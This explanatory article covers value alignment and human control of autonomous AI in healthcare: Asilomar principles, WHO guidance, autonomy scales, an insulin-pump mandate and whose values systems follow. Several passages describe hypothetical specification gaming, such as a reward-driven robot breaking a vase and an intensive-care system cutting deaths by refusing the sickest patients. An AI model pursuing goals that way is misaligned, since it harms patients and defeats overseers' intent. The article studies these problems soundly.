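# Value alignment and human control of highly autonomous AI in healthcare and beyond

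## The two requirements and where they come from

Value alignment and human control are two requirements that researchers, governments and health bodies place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to act with little human involvement. Value alignment means that a system's goals and actions match the values of the people it serves or affects. Human control means that people decide whether a system may make a given decision, and on what terms. The best-known version of both requirements is in the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements from a January 2017 conference in California. Both ideas have since entered medical ethics, mainly through the World Health Organization (WHO).

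Health services have adopted AI faster than they have written rules for it. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region use AI for diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy to govern it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*.

### Basic terms

A large language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, summarise records and hold a conversation. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions and chooses each action itself. Most agents are now built around a language model. For example, a system that reads a blood test result, books a repeat test and writes to the patient is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that explains what the test measures is only answering a question.

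Delegation means that a person or organization hands a decision to a system while keeping the authority to take it back. It comes in degrees. Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate insulin doses for patients with diabetes. If a nurse must approve each dose before the pump delivers it, a human is in the loop. If the pump delivers the doses by itself while the nurse watches a screen and can stop it, a human is on the loop. Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely, for any arrangement in which people stay involved in checking the system's work, so a hospital that promises a human in the loop may not mean that someone approves every decision.

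### The Asilomar wording

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, convened the 2017 conference. According to Gizmodo, the participants included engineers, programmers, roboticists, physicists, economists, philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars. The organisers had compiled a long list of opinions from published reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed it into a draft. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, proposed several new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. A final survey then asked all the participants about every version. The institute reported in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that each of the 23 principles on the final list had the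 support of at least 90% of the participants.

Both requirements come from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has gathered 5,720 signatures. Principle 10, Value Alignment, states that "Highly autonomous AI systems should be designed so that their goals and behaviors can ..." Principle 16, Human Control, states that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems ..." The first makes designers responsible for meeting the requirement, while the second gives that responsibility to whoever decides to use the system. A resolution introduced in the California Legislature, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), repeated every principle word for word and put the signatories at 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people.

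A 90% vote shows that the people in the room found the sentences acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on what the sentences require. Later that year, the writer Ariel Conn interviewed signatories for the institute, and those interviews suggest that they did not agree.

### What the signatories disagreed about

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine learning methods behind current AI, thought "assured" was too strong. He argued that much of what people value is innate and that machine learning, philosophy and introspection may not be able to bring all of it out, so perfect alignment may be impossible. He would have preferred something like "we'll do our best" (Conn, 2017, *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*). His objection applies less to assurance as safety engineers understand it, which is an argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable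 for a stated use, than to a guarantee. A promise to do one's best would also give a hospital or a regulator very little to check.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted to remove the word "highly" from the principle. He told Conn that even a system with little autonomy should match human values, and that designers should start enforcing the principle on existing systems. Francesca Rossi, then a research scientist at IBM, called the principle the one closest to her heart but wanted to broaden it further to cover systems that work alongside a person who makes the final decision.

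For medicine, Rossi's amendment probably matters most. A program that marks suspicious shadows on a scan for a radiologist has hardly any autonomy, and the radiologist writes the report. But if the developers tuned it to miss almost nothing and accepted many false alarms in return, they made a value judgment, before the radiologist saw the image, about how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one early cancer. Under the 2017 wording, a hospital could reply that the program is not highly autonomous and that principle 10 does not apply.

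The phrase "human values" leaves a larger gap. Stefano Ermon of Stanford University pointed out that people from different cultures and backgrounds will disagree about what those values are. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, added that even the values people share change with time. Even if everybody agreed, a machine could do harm without malfunctioning, by competently pursuing a badly stated goal. Stuart Russell, who helped to develop the idea of value alignment, compares this problem to the story of King Midas, who wanted to be rich but asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and so lost his food and his family.

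Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, objected that it was unclear what violating the human control principle would mean. People build AI systems, so somebody has, in some sense, delegated every decision a system makes. He took the principle to mean that people want to choose consciously which decisions machines make. His example in Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, was a walking robot. Nobody chooses where each foot lands, but somebody has accepted that the robot will choose, as long as no higher command conflicts.

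Footsteps are an easy case because the decision is narrow. Greene worried about systems that behave flexibly, and asked how anyone can "delegate anything without delegating everything". A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. A machine may lack those background assumptions, and then the person delegating has handed over far more than they meant to. Greene still liked the spirit of the rule, which he took to be that a person either makes each decision or specifically hands it to the machine. But he thought the rule would be especially hard to put into practice with open-ended systems, which now include AI agents.

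### Why medicine took up both ideas

Medical ethics already had a vocabulary for these questions. It commonly uses four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared these with six lists of AI principles, including the Asilomar list. The four principles covered most of the content of the 47 in those lists. The group, which included Rossi, added only a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and can tell who is accountable for it.

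Floridi and colleagues quoted principle 16, and their reading of autonomy bears directly on it. In ordinary medicine, autonomy is patients' right to decide about their own treatment, and they mostly lose it involuntarily, when illness takes away their capacity to decide. With AI, people willingly give up some of their decision-making. Floridi and colleagues therefore treated autonomy as the power to choose whether to make a decision oneself or delegate it. On this "decide-to-delegate" model, a person may hand a decision to a machine for a good reason, such as the machine being better at it, but must remain able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The person must also choose with some knowledge of how the machine would act in their place.

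This partly answers Greene. Letting a machine make a decision violates the human control principle if nobody chose to hand the decision over, or if nobody can reverse that choice. Floridi and colleagues also noted that some people in society have more power to choose than others. This matters a great deal in hospitals, where the people who buy a system are seldom the patients it affects.

WHO (2021) issued its first global report on AI in health on 28 June 2021, the work of a group of 20 experts. Effy Vayena, one of the group's two chairs, had co-authored AI4People. The first of the report's six principles is to protect human autonomy, which in health care, according to the summary, "means that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The body of the text, which the International Telecommunication Union reissued as *Ethics and governance of artificial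 intelligence for health* (ITU, 2022), says "full control". The measures that follow suggest a milder meaning than the literal one, which would forbid delegating any medical decision. People should be able to choose whether to use an AI system for a particular decision and to vary how much discretion stays with the clinician; systems might rank several options instead of giving one answer; clinicians should be able to override the result; and machine autonomy should be "intrinsically reversible", a phrase that also appears in AI4People.

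The same principle also requires alignment. Designers should make systems conform "demonstrably and systematically" to ethical principles and human rights, and human oversight should include monitoring of human values and moral considerations while the system is in use. WHO joins the two requirements because patients depend on health professionals to tell them what is wrong and what the options are, so professionals owe them a special duty. The experts argued that when a clinician hands over a clinical task to software, the people who program the software come under the same ethical obligations. Patients can then expect the software, like the doctor, to work for their good and not to take their choices away.

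Language models came into clinical use sooner than the experts had foreseen. WHO first published its supplementary guidance on large multi-modal models, which take in images, sensor readings and other data as well as text, on 18 January 2024, with over 40 recommendations, according to Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024). WHO's *Artificial intelligence* page lists an edition dated 25 March 2025. The 2024 version, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), keeps the shorter form of the autonomy principle, without the word "full". The experts also advised developers to design for agreed values and governments to insist on corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system. Another WHO paper is stricter. Its central principle, according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities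 in health AI*, is that AI should augment human judgement and not automate it, which leaves much less room for delegation than the 2021 measures do.

### How each requirement depends on the other

Yampolskiy connected the two requirements in remarks to Conn. He said people are content to let machines decide as long as the decisions are ones they would make themselves if they were clever enough and had enough data and time. They want to intervene only where the machine's decision differs from theirs, and finding those cases "is exactly the unsolved Value Alignment Problem".

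ITU's text gives the example of a system for diagnosing skin cancer that has learned from images of one skin colour and may give inaccurate results for patients with another. A dermatologist may have full authority to overrule it, but to use that authority well she has to know which patients the system is less accurate for. If she does not, she can either examine every lesion herself, in which case the system saves her no work, or trust it and be wrong about the patients it serves worst. Her attention will probably slip as well. John Havens, who then directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, thought the most dangerous arrangement was one in which people are told to sit back because the system works 99% of the time.

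Alignment in turn depends on control. People can't write down in advance everything they value, and their values change. Anca Dragan, a colleague of Russell's at Berkeley, described to Conn an approach in which a machine stays uncertain about its objective and treats what people tell it as evidence of what they really want. Such a machine can become better aligned with human values only if people can still correct it. Uncertainty about the objective also underlies a formal argument for keeping an off switch.

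Yampolskiy treats control as a means to good decisions, so it stops mattering if the decisions are good enough. That may be adequate for traffic lights, but it leaves something out in medicine. A competent patient may refuse an operation, and the surgeon must respect her refusal even if the operation would help her. Floridi and colleagues wrote of the "intrinsic value of human choice", at least where the decision is significant. In the widest sense of "values", a system aligned with the patient's values would respect her wish to choose, so a loss of control would be a kind of misalignment. But in practice hospitals judge a system by accuracy and health outcomes, and a system can do well on both while leaving patients no say, so there is good reason to ask about control separately.

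That makes four combinations, and WHO's 2024 guidance happens to contain a case close to each.

A pilot project in several American health-care systems comes closest to being both aligned and controlled. A language model read patients' messages and drafted replies for their doctors. Patients and staff could share the goal of relieving doctors, who were wearing themselves out on thousands of messages. The drafts needed heavy editing, so the system was far from perfectly aligned, but doctors kept control by doing that editing.

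A system can be aligned and still be outside the control of the people it affects. As AI becomes part of routine care, patients who are uneasy about it may be unable to refuse it, because there is no other option nearby or their clinician can no longer provide the care without it. Suppose the tool is accurate and does them good. The hospital's managers chose to delegate to it, which meets principle 16's requirement that "humans" make that choice, but the patients did not make it.

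Humans can have control over a model that is not aligned with their needs. For example, a health ministry in a low-income country might ask a model to summarise how to treat a disease, and the model, which has learned mostly from material produced in rich countries, might describe an approach that only a rich country could follow. The ministry is free to reject the summary, but will do so only if somebody notices that the advice assumes drugs or equipment the country does not have.

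The last case is a person without medical training who asks a chatbot a question and gets a false answer. The system has failed to serve her, and she cannot tell, because a false answer reads just like a true one and she may have no other source to compare it with. She chose to ask, and on paper she has as much control as the ministry, which also received bad advice. But the ministry can employ people to recognise bad advice.

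## Writing down what is handed over

Joshua Greene took the human control principle to require that people be specific about which decisions they hand to machines, so someone has to write down what each decision is. A mandate is a written statement of which decisions a system may take, for whom, within what limits and until when. Hospitals already write similar documents for people, such as standing orders that let nurses give a vaccine without asking a doctor each time.

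*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, recommends keeping a register of everything a team has delegated, with the reasons and the performance so far. Unrecorded delegation violates its rules. Organisations under pressure to produce more tend to delegate more and more, and the framework requires that a team can return any task to a person without embarrassment.

### Describing the decision

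In the earlier example, an agent follows up blood tests by booking repeats and writing to patients. Its decisions affect the patient and everyone else waiting for the same appointments. It can see the test result and the medical record, but if the patient told a receptionist yesterday that she had stopped taking her tablets, it can't see that unless somebody typed it in. The clinic also has to list what the agent is allowed to do, which is usually less than it can do, since software that can book an appointment can generally cancel one too.

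*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it. They include how serious a failure would be, how long the task runs, how hard it is to check the result and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The paper counts drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. In the blood test example, a clinic can cancel a repeat test, but it can't take back a letter telling a patient that she may have leukaemia. It would therefore be reasonable to let the agent book tests by itself but only draft the letters.

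A doctor's right to stop an agent's letters is useful only if she has time to exercise it. She has no time if the letters go out seconds after the laboratory releases a result, but she can read them first if the agent holds them until the evening. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to get one's way, and real authority, the capacity to do so. A mandate should name the person who can veto an act and explain how that person will find out about it in time.

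### Scales of autonomy

The clinic then has to choose an autonomy level, which is how much of the decision the system carries out without a person acting or approving. Scales of autonomy predate modern AI, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for remotely operating undersea equipment.

A single scale of automation works badly for a system that is highly automated in one respect and manual in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A bedside heart monitor, for example, collects and analyses the signal automatically but leaves staff to choose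 and give the treatment. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by its effect on the performance of the people who work with it, and then by its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, guidance for medical electrical equipment uses four slightly different functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. Including monitoring is helpful because someone or something has to watch what happens after the action.

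Surgeons mostly use a scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. It runs from no autonomy (Level 0) through robot assistance, task autonomy, conditional autonomy and high autonomy to full autonomy (Level 5). Robots that help place dental implants illustrate the lower levels. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* explains that at Level 1 the dentist holds the drill while the robot steadies it and restricts its movement. At Level 2, the robot drills the hole itself, following a plan made beforehand, and the dentist supervises. A Level 3 robot also generates the plan for the individual patient.

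Most surgical robots have little autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 robots in the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. According to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, no robot had reached Level 5 by July 2026. Lee and colleagues also warned that a robot's level does not measure its risk, which depends on the procedure.

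The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale for classifying software in the codes that American doctors use to report and bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the CPT Editorial Panel revised in May 2026, classifies software by its output. Assistive software presents relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a physician. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician taking part, and it has three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software acts unless somebody stops it, and it must leave a reasonable opportunity to do so. At Level III, it starts treatment and continues until a physician intervenes. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that the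 panel made the revision partly because applicants had found it hard to distinguish assistive from augmentative software.

For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time |
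| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off switch as the only control |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a simple one can have high autonomy on a narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. A program that can only do arithmetic and runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy but little power to act on the world. For a hospital, buying a more capable model is therefore no reason to supervise it less.

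### Where the scales disagree

The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, copies the movements a surgeon makes at a console and does nothing by itself. This makes it Level 1 on Lee and colleagues' scale, which has no Level 0. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts such robots at Level 0, together with ordinary surgery by hand. A timeline in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* puts the da Vinci at Level 0 at its approval in 2000 and at Level 2 for a tongue operation in 2005.

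The disagreement about TSolution One's autonomy matters more than whether the da Vinci is Level 0 or Level 1. TSolution One plans a knee or hip replacement for the individual patient and then mills the bone automatically while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues rate it Level 3, but since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that no cleared system has any autonomy and that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. On that view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for safety, even while the robot is cutting and she is looking at a screen.

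The word "autonomous" is no more reliable. Software at the AMA's autonomous Level I makes a diagnosis alone but then waits for a physician to accept or reject its recommendation. An agent that suggests actions and waits for approval would probably be at the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. The classifications differ because the AMA's depends on who interprets the data, while Feng and colleagues' depends on how much the user has to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues call level 2 "collaborator" and level 3 "consultant", because their names describe the user's role. A hospital that reads "consultant" in a brochure should find out whether the word refers to the software or the doctor.

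A level can be a useful label on a mandate, but it can't replace a list of decisions.

### An insulin pump, decision by decision

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it day and night. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, which damages the body over time, and too much can make them lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm that connects the two.

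The usual type is a hybrid closed loop. The algorithm raises or lowers the background flow of insulin and gives occasional correction doses, but the patient still tells the system about meals and exercise. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, describe how work moves from the patient to the system as automation increases. The table simplifies their account.

| Task | Pump that only pauses for low glucose | Hybrid closed loop | No meal announcements | No announcements at all |
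|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing low glucose | System | System | System | System |
| Correcting high glucose | Patient | Shared | System | System |
| Covering meals | Patient | Patient | System | System |
| Exercise and illness | Patient | Patient | Patient | System |
| Equipment failure | Patient | Patient | Patient | Patient |

The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues fit a hybrid system well. The system acquires glucose readings automatically, but the patient enters information about food. The system then analyzes the information and chooses the dose, with some input from the patient at meals, and the pump delivers every dose. On the AMA's scale, the system looks like autonomous Level III because it treats until someone intervenes. But the AMA's definition assigns oversight to a physician or another health professional, while in a hybrid system it is the patient who can stop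 the pump at dinner.

No one can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it. The system can only reduce later delivery, and the patient can eat sugar. Insulin under the skin also acts slowly, so an algorithm that waits for clear evidence of a meal will respond too late. To address this, the open-source algorithm OpenAPS, which patients and their families began developing before any commercial system existed, gives many very small doses early and reduces the background flow to compensate.

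All of this depends on the sensor, because the algorithm cannot choose a dose without readings. Lal and colleagues point out that a gap in readings is worst when it comes before or during a rise in glucose. Commercial systems typically fall back to a limited or manual mode, in which the pump delivers a preset background flow and the patient checks her glucose with a finger-prick and decides on any further doses. She must then make a decision she delegated months ago, without warning and possibly at three in the morning, so she needs to remember how. A sensor that keeps sending wrong numbers is more dangerous than one that stops, because the algorithm will go on dosing from them. If the tube is blocked or detached, the algorithm chooses a sensible dose that never reaches the body.

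The next decision to hand over is the meal dose. Automated systems still relied on announcements of meals and exercise in October 2026, according to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. The longest trial without announcements, CLOSE-IT, used an OpenAPS system. After 12 weeks of announcing meals, half of the adults stopped and half continued for another 12 weeks. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time with glucose in the target range, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, though the uncertainty ranged from an hour and a half less time in range to 25 minutes more. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Commercial developers are at an earlier stage. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reported encouraging results from the first human trial of one new algorithm,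 with 24 adults.

Never having to count carbohydrates may be worth half an hour a day, but that is for the patient to judge. Some patients may still want to dose for their own meals, as the new consensus on such systems acknowledges (HCPLive, *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?*, 2026). Users of the open-source systems can choose at each meal whether to do so, which comes closer to the human control principle than a setting the manufacturer fixes for everyone.

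### Why no instruction is complete

Greene's question of how to delegate anything without delegating everything hardly arises for an insulin pump, which can only deliver insulin, but it does for an open-ended agent. If a clinic tells an agent to reduce missed appointments, the agent could send reminders, but the instruction also doesn't rule out phoning patients at midnight, booking two people into every slot, or removing from the list the patients who miss appointments most often, who may well be the sickest.

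Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why such contracts hardly ever exist. The parties can't foresee everything, and thinking through and drafting more terms takes time and money. There are some facts a court can't verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, since nobody means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Designers of AI systems face very similar obstacles when they specify what a system should pursue, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that getting it partly wrong is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

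They illustrate this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. One day a vase stands in its path. The robot earns its reward for moving boxes and loses nothing for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk round it, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the terms missing from her contract, and both sides know this when they make the agreement.

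This largely answers Greene. People can delegate one thing without delegating everything because shared norms cover the rest. Today's language models have absorbed many of those norms from text, and a robot running on one would probably avoid the vase. They are weaker on local particulars, such as which patients on a ward must not be given bad news by letter. They also cannot be deterred by the threat of losing wages. Tomašev and colleagues describe current systems as having a wide "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without question unless a safety rule is triggered.

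In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) rejects exact obedience as a solution, because human orders are ambiguous and sometimes conflict. For example, a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway would stop there if it obeyed "stop the car" literally.

### Filling the gaps

The safest remedy is a narrow scope, because a system with few possible actions meets few situations that its designers failed to imagine. But the remaining work stays with people, who may do it badly. Hybrid insulin systems, for example, rely on patients to enter every meal and estimate its carbohydrates. Many users, especially younger ones, struggle to do this correctly, and many of them miss their glucose targets as a result.

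Hard limits, such as a maximum dose, hold even when the system's reasoning or its sensor is wrong. But they hold whatever the reason for crossing them, so the cap that protects a patient from a faulty sensor also holds back insulin that she needs after a very large meal. Broader limits work less well. A general rule to disturb the surroundings as little as possible seems to protect the vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and that nobody cares about vases. Then they imagine that the vase is sacred and that the patients believe breaking it would slow their recovery. No fixed rule gives the right result in both cases. Limits therefore work best on quantities that a machine can measure, and it can't measure much of what people care about.

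The third remedy is a duty to ask. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and to question it or get a person to confirm. Asking takes up people's attention, and Feng and colleagues worry that people who receive many requests for approval will start to rubber-stamp them. They also worry that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are important enough to ask about. Models also tend to go along with what they are told, which makes them less likely to challenge an instruction. And somebody has to be available to reply, so a duty to ask is of little use when, for example, the agent runs a pump and the pump's owner is asleep. Deferral, which means passing single cases to a person, needs its own rules.

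Narrow scope should come first, because it leaves fewer unforeseen cases for the other two to handle. Someone must be responsible for any that remain. Economists who study incomplete contracts stress that someone must have the authority to decide what the contract does not settle, and a mandate can assign that authority in one sentence: the system may do only what the mandate lists, and a named person decides about new cases.

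### A model mandate

A mandate also has to end. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital permission that ties an agent to a responsible human, expires at a set time and can be withdrawn earlier. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. These would lapse when the agent's tools or setting change. A change of patients deserves the same caution. Bellini reported that the twiist insulin system needed a new clearance before it could serve people with type 2 diabetes.

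The mandate below is for a hybrid insulin system at home. The figures are illustrative, and a clinician would set them for each patient.

1. Task: the system adjusts background insulin and gives small correction doses, day and night.
2. Patient: one named adult with type 1 diabetes, who has agreed to these terms and has shown that she can manage her insulin by hand.
3. Information: the system uses sensor readings, past doses, and the meals and exercise that the patient enters. It cannot detect illness, alcohol or a detached tube.
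4. Patient's decisions: she enters meals and confirms meal doses, and can switch the automation off at any time without giving a reason.
5. Clinic's decisions: only the clinic changes the dose limits and the settings for insulin sensitivity.
6. Limits: the system gives at most 2 units of correction insulin in any hour, and no insulin when glucose is below 3.9 mmol/l or likely to fall below it within 30 minutes.
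7. Duty to ask: if glucose stays above 14 mmol/l for an hour, the system sounds an alarm and asks the patient to check the tube and her glucose.
8. Sensor failure: after 20 minutes without a reading, the pump sounds an alarm and returns to the preset background flow. The patient tests her blood and decides on further doses until readings resume.
9. Everything else: the system may do nothing that this mandate does not list. The patient's diabetes nurse decides about new cases, and the clinic's on-call doctor does so at night.
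10. Responsibility and end: a named consultant answers for this mandate. It expires after six months, or earlier if the software or sensor model changes, the patient becomes pregnant, or she or the consultant withdraws it.

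## Stating whose values the system must serve

A mandate also has to state whose values the system follows, because most of its limits involve trade-offs that a patient, her clinic and her insurer may each want to make differently. For example, the mandate for the insulin system requires it to stop delivery when glucose is likely to fall below 3.9 mmol/l. A lower limit would reduce the long-term damage from high glucose but increase the immediate risk that the patient passes out.

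### What a system could follow

The Asilomar principle refers to "human values", which could mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, which are easiest to tell apart in a hard case. Suppose a 78-year-old woman has failing kidneys. Dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, would probably prolong her life, but she would spend much of three days a week in a clinic. She understands this and refuses dialysis. The hospital uses an AI agent to plan her care.

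| Target | The agent does what... | What happens to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | It books no dialysis at all, not even a few sessions to ease her breathing that she would have welcomed |
| Expressed intentions | she means | It rules out long-term dialysis but asks her about a short course |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour suggests she prefers | It finds ten years of kept appointments and books dialysis |
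| Informed preferences | she would want if rational and informed | It checks that she knows about dialysis at home, then follows her answer |
| Interests | is objectively best for her | It presses for dialysis, if it ranks a longer life above her wish to choose |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | It respects her refusal, if she or society thinks that right |

Following her intentions works fairly well here because she is competent and has made up her mind. Gabriel goes beyond intentions because people can form them on bad information or intend harm to others, and because a system will face situations for which nobody has formed any intention.

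Revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, are an incomplete guide to what patients value, although hospitals already hold the data. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A patient may keep her appointments because she wants to live as long as possible, or because she likes the nurse. Behaviour also gives little information about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. And people who have had few opportunities learn to expect less, so a patient whom hospitals have treated badly may decline care that she would want from a better one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

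Informed preferences suit medicine better, since doctors already have to explain a treatment before a patient agrees to it. The danger is that someone has to correct the woman's preferences by working out what she would want if she were rational, and a hospital that considers it irrational to refuse a longer life will always conclude that she really wants dialysis. Her interests do not decide what the system should do either, because most accounts of well-being include both health and autonomy, which conflict in her case.

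Gabriel favours values, because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm somebody else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition is too vague to apply. It defines values more narrowly, as the criteria people use in making choices and care about for their own sake. The woman's criterion might be spending her remaining time at home. That is more useful to a care planner than "no dialysis", because it also helps decide whether to send her to hospital if she gets a chest infection.

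In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for systems with a broad remit. People construct preferences from their values when they have to choose, sometimes cannot rank two options at all, and change their minds. They propose instead to align each system with norms for its role, which everyone with a stake in it would negotiate. A good assistant, on their account, admits that it is unsure what a person wants and does not pretend to know which of two hard options is better. It helps her make an informed choice without manipulating her.

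This fits medicine well, because doctors and nurses already work under written duties for their roles. In the dialysis case, the agent would check that the woman has understood, record her decision and arrange care at home. But the word "assistant" does not specify whom the agent assists, and it could be the hospital, which is paying for it.

### Patient, clinician, hospital, payer and public

At least five parties have a stake in the woman's decision. She wants to be at home. Her doctor wants her to live, and may also worry that the family will blame him if she dies. The hospital has a limited number of dialysis machines and publishes its survival figures. An insurer or a public health service would pay for the treatment. The public, which finances much of health care through taxes and premiums, has an interest in fair access.

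Her refusal happens to save the payer money, so a system designed around the payer's goals would have little reason to check whether she had understood the choice. One designed around the hospital's survival figures might keep asking her to reconsider. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) gives a worse example of a hospital's goal displacing the patient's. A system told to minimise deaths in intensive care could succeed by refusing to admit the sickest patients. The paper is about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, but a simple scheduling program could make the same mistake.

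A mandate can assign each party a different decision. The clinician decides which treatments are medically reasonable, and the patient decides whether to accept one. The payer and the public decide which treatments are available, but they should do so openly and in advance. If the software instead weighs their interests internally, neither the patient nor the clinician can see that it has done so.

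### How far medical ethics narrows the choice

The four principles of medical ethics limit what the agent may do. Respect for autonomy forbids it from booking dialysis against the woman's will. Beneficence and non-maleficence forbid it from encouraging her refusal in order to free a machine, and justice forbids it from offering dialysis only to patients with good insurance. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that autonomy often takes precedence when the principles conflict.

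The principles are less helpful if the details change. Suppose the woman's husband died last month and her doctor suspects depression. Respect for autonomy is a reason to accept her refusal, but also a reason to wait until she is more herself. Justice might require equal treatment or priority for the worst off. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found convergence on five broad ideas, including justice and non-maleficence, but substantial disagreement about what they mean, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. A developer therefore can't work out what to build from a hospital's requirement that "the system shall respect patient autonomy."

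### Turning a value into a number

Software that recommends treatment has to turn values into numbers, and the treatment threshold is the clearest case. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a patient has a disease, and the only choice is whether to treat now. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a person who is sick, and *C* the harm of treating a person who is healthy. Treatment brings the benefit *B* with probability *p* and the harm *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it does more good than harm when

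*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is to treat when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Only the ratio of benefit (*B*) to harm (*C*) matters, so both can be measured in any common unit. A program that recommends treatment above a probability of 10% implicitly sets *B* at nine times *C*, whether or not its developers considered that ratio.

In a simplified example, two patients each have a 15% chance of tuberculosis. Treatment lasts for months and can numb the fingers. Both patients value a cure at 100 points. One, a retired accountant, rates the burden of the side effects at 5 points, and the other, a cellist, rates it at 25. Patients risk side effects whether or not they have the disease, so the burden makes up all of *C* and also reduces *B*.

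| | Accountant | Cellist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if sick (*B*) | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| Harm if healthy (*C*) | 5 | 25 |
| Threshold, *C* / (*B* + *C*) | 5% | 25% |
| Decision at 15% | Treat | Do not treat yet |

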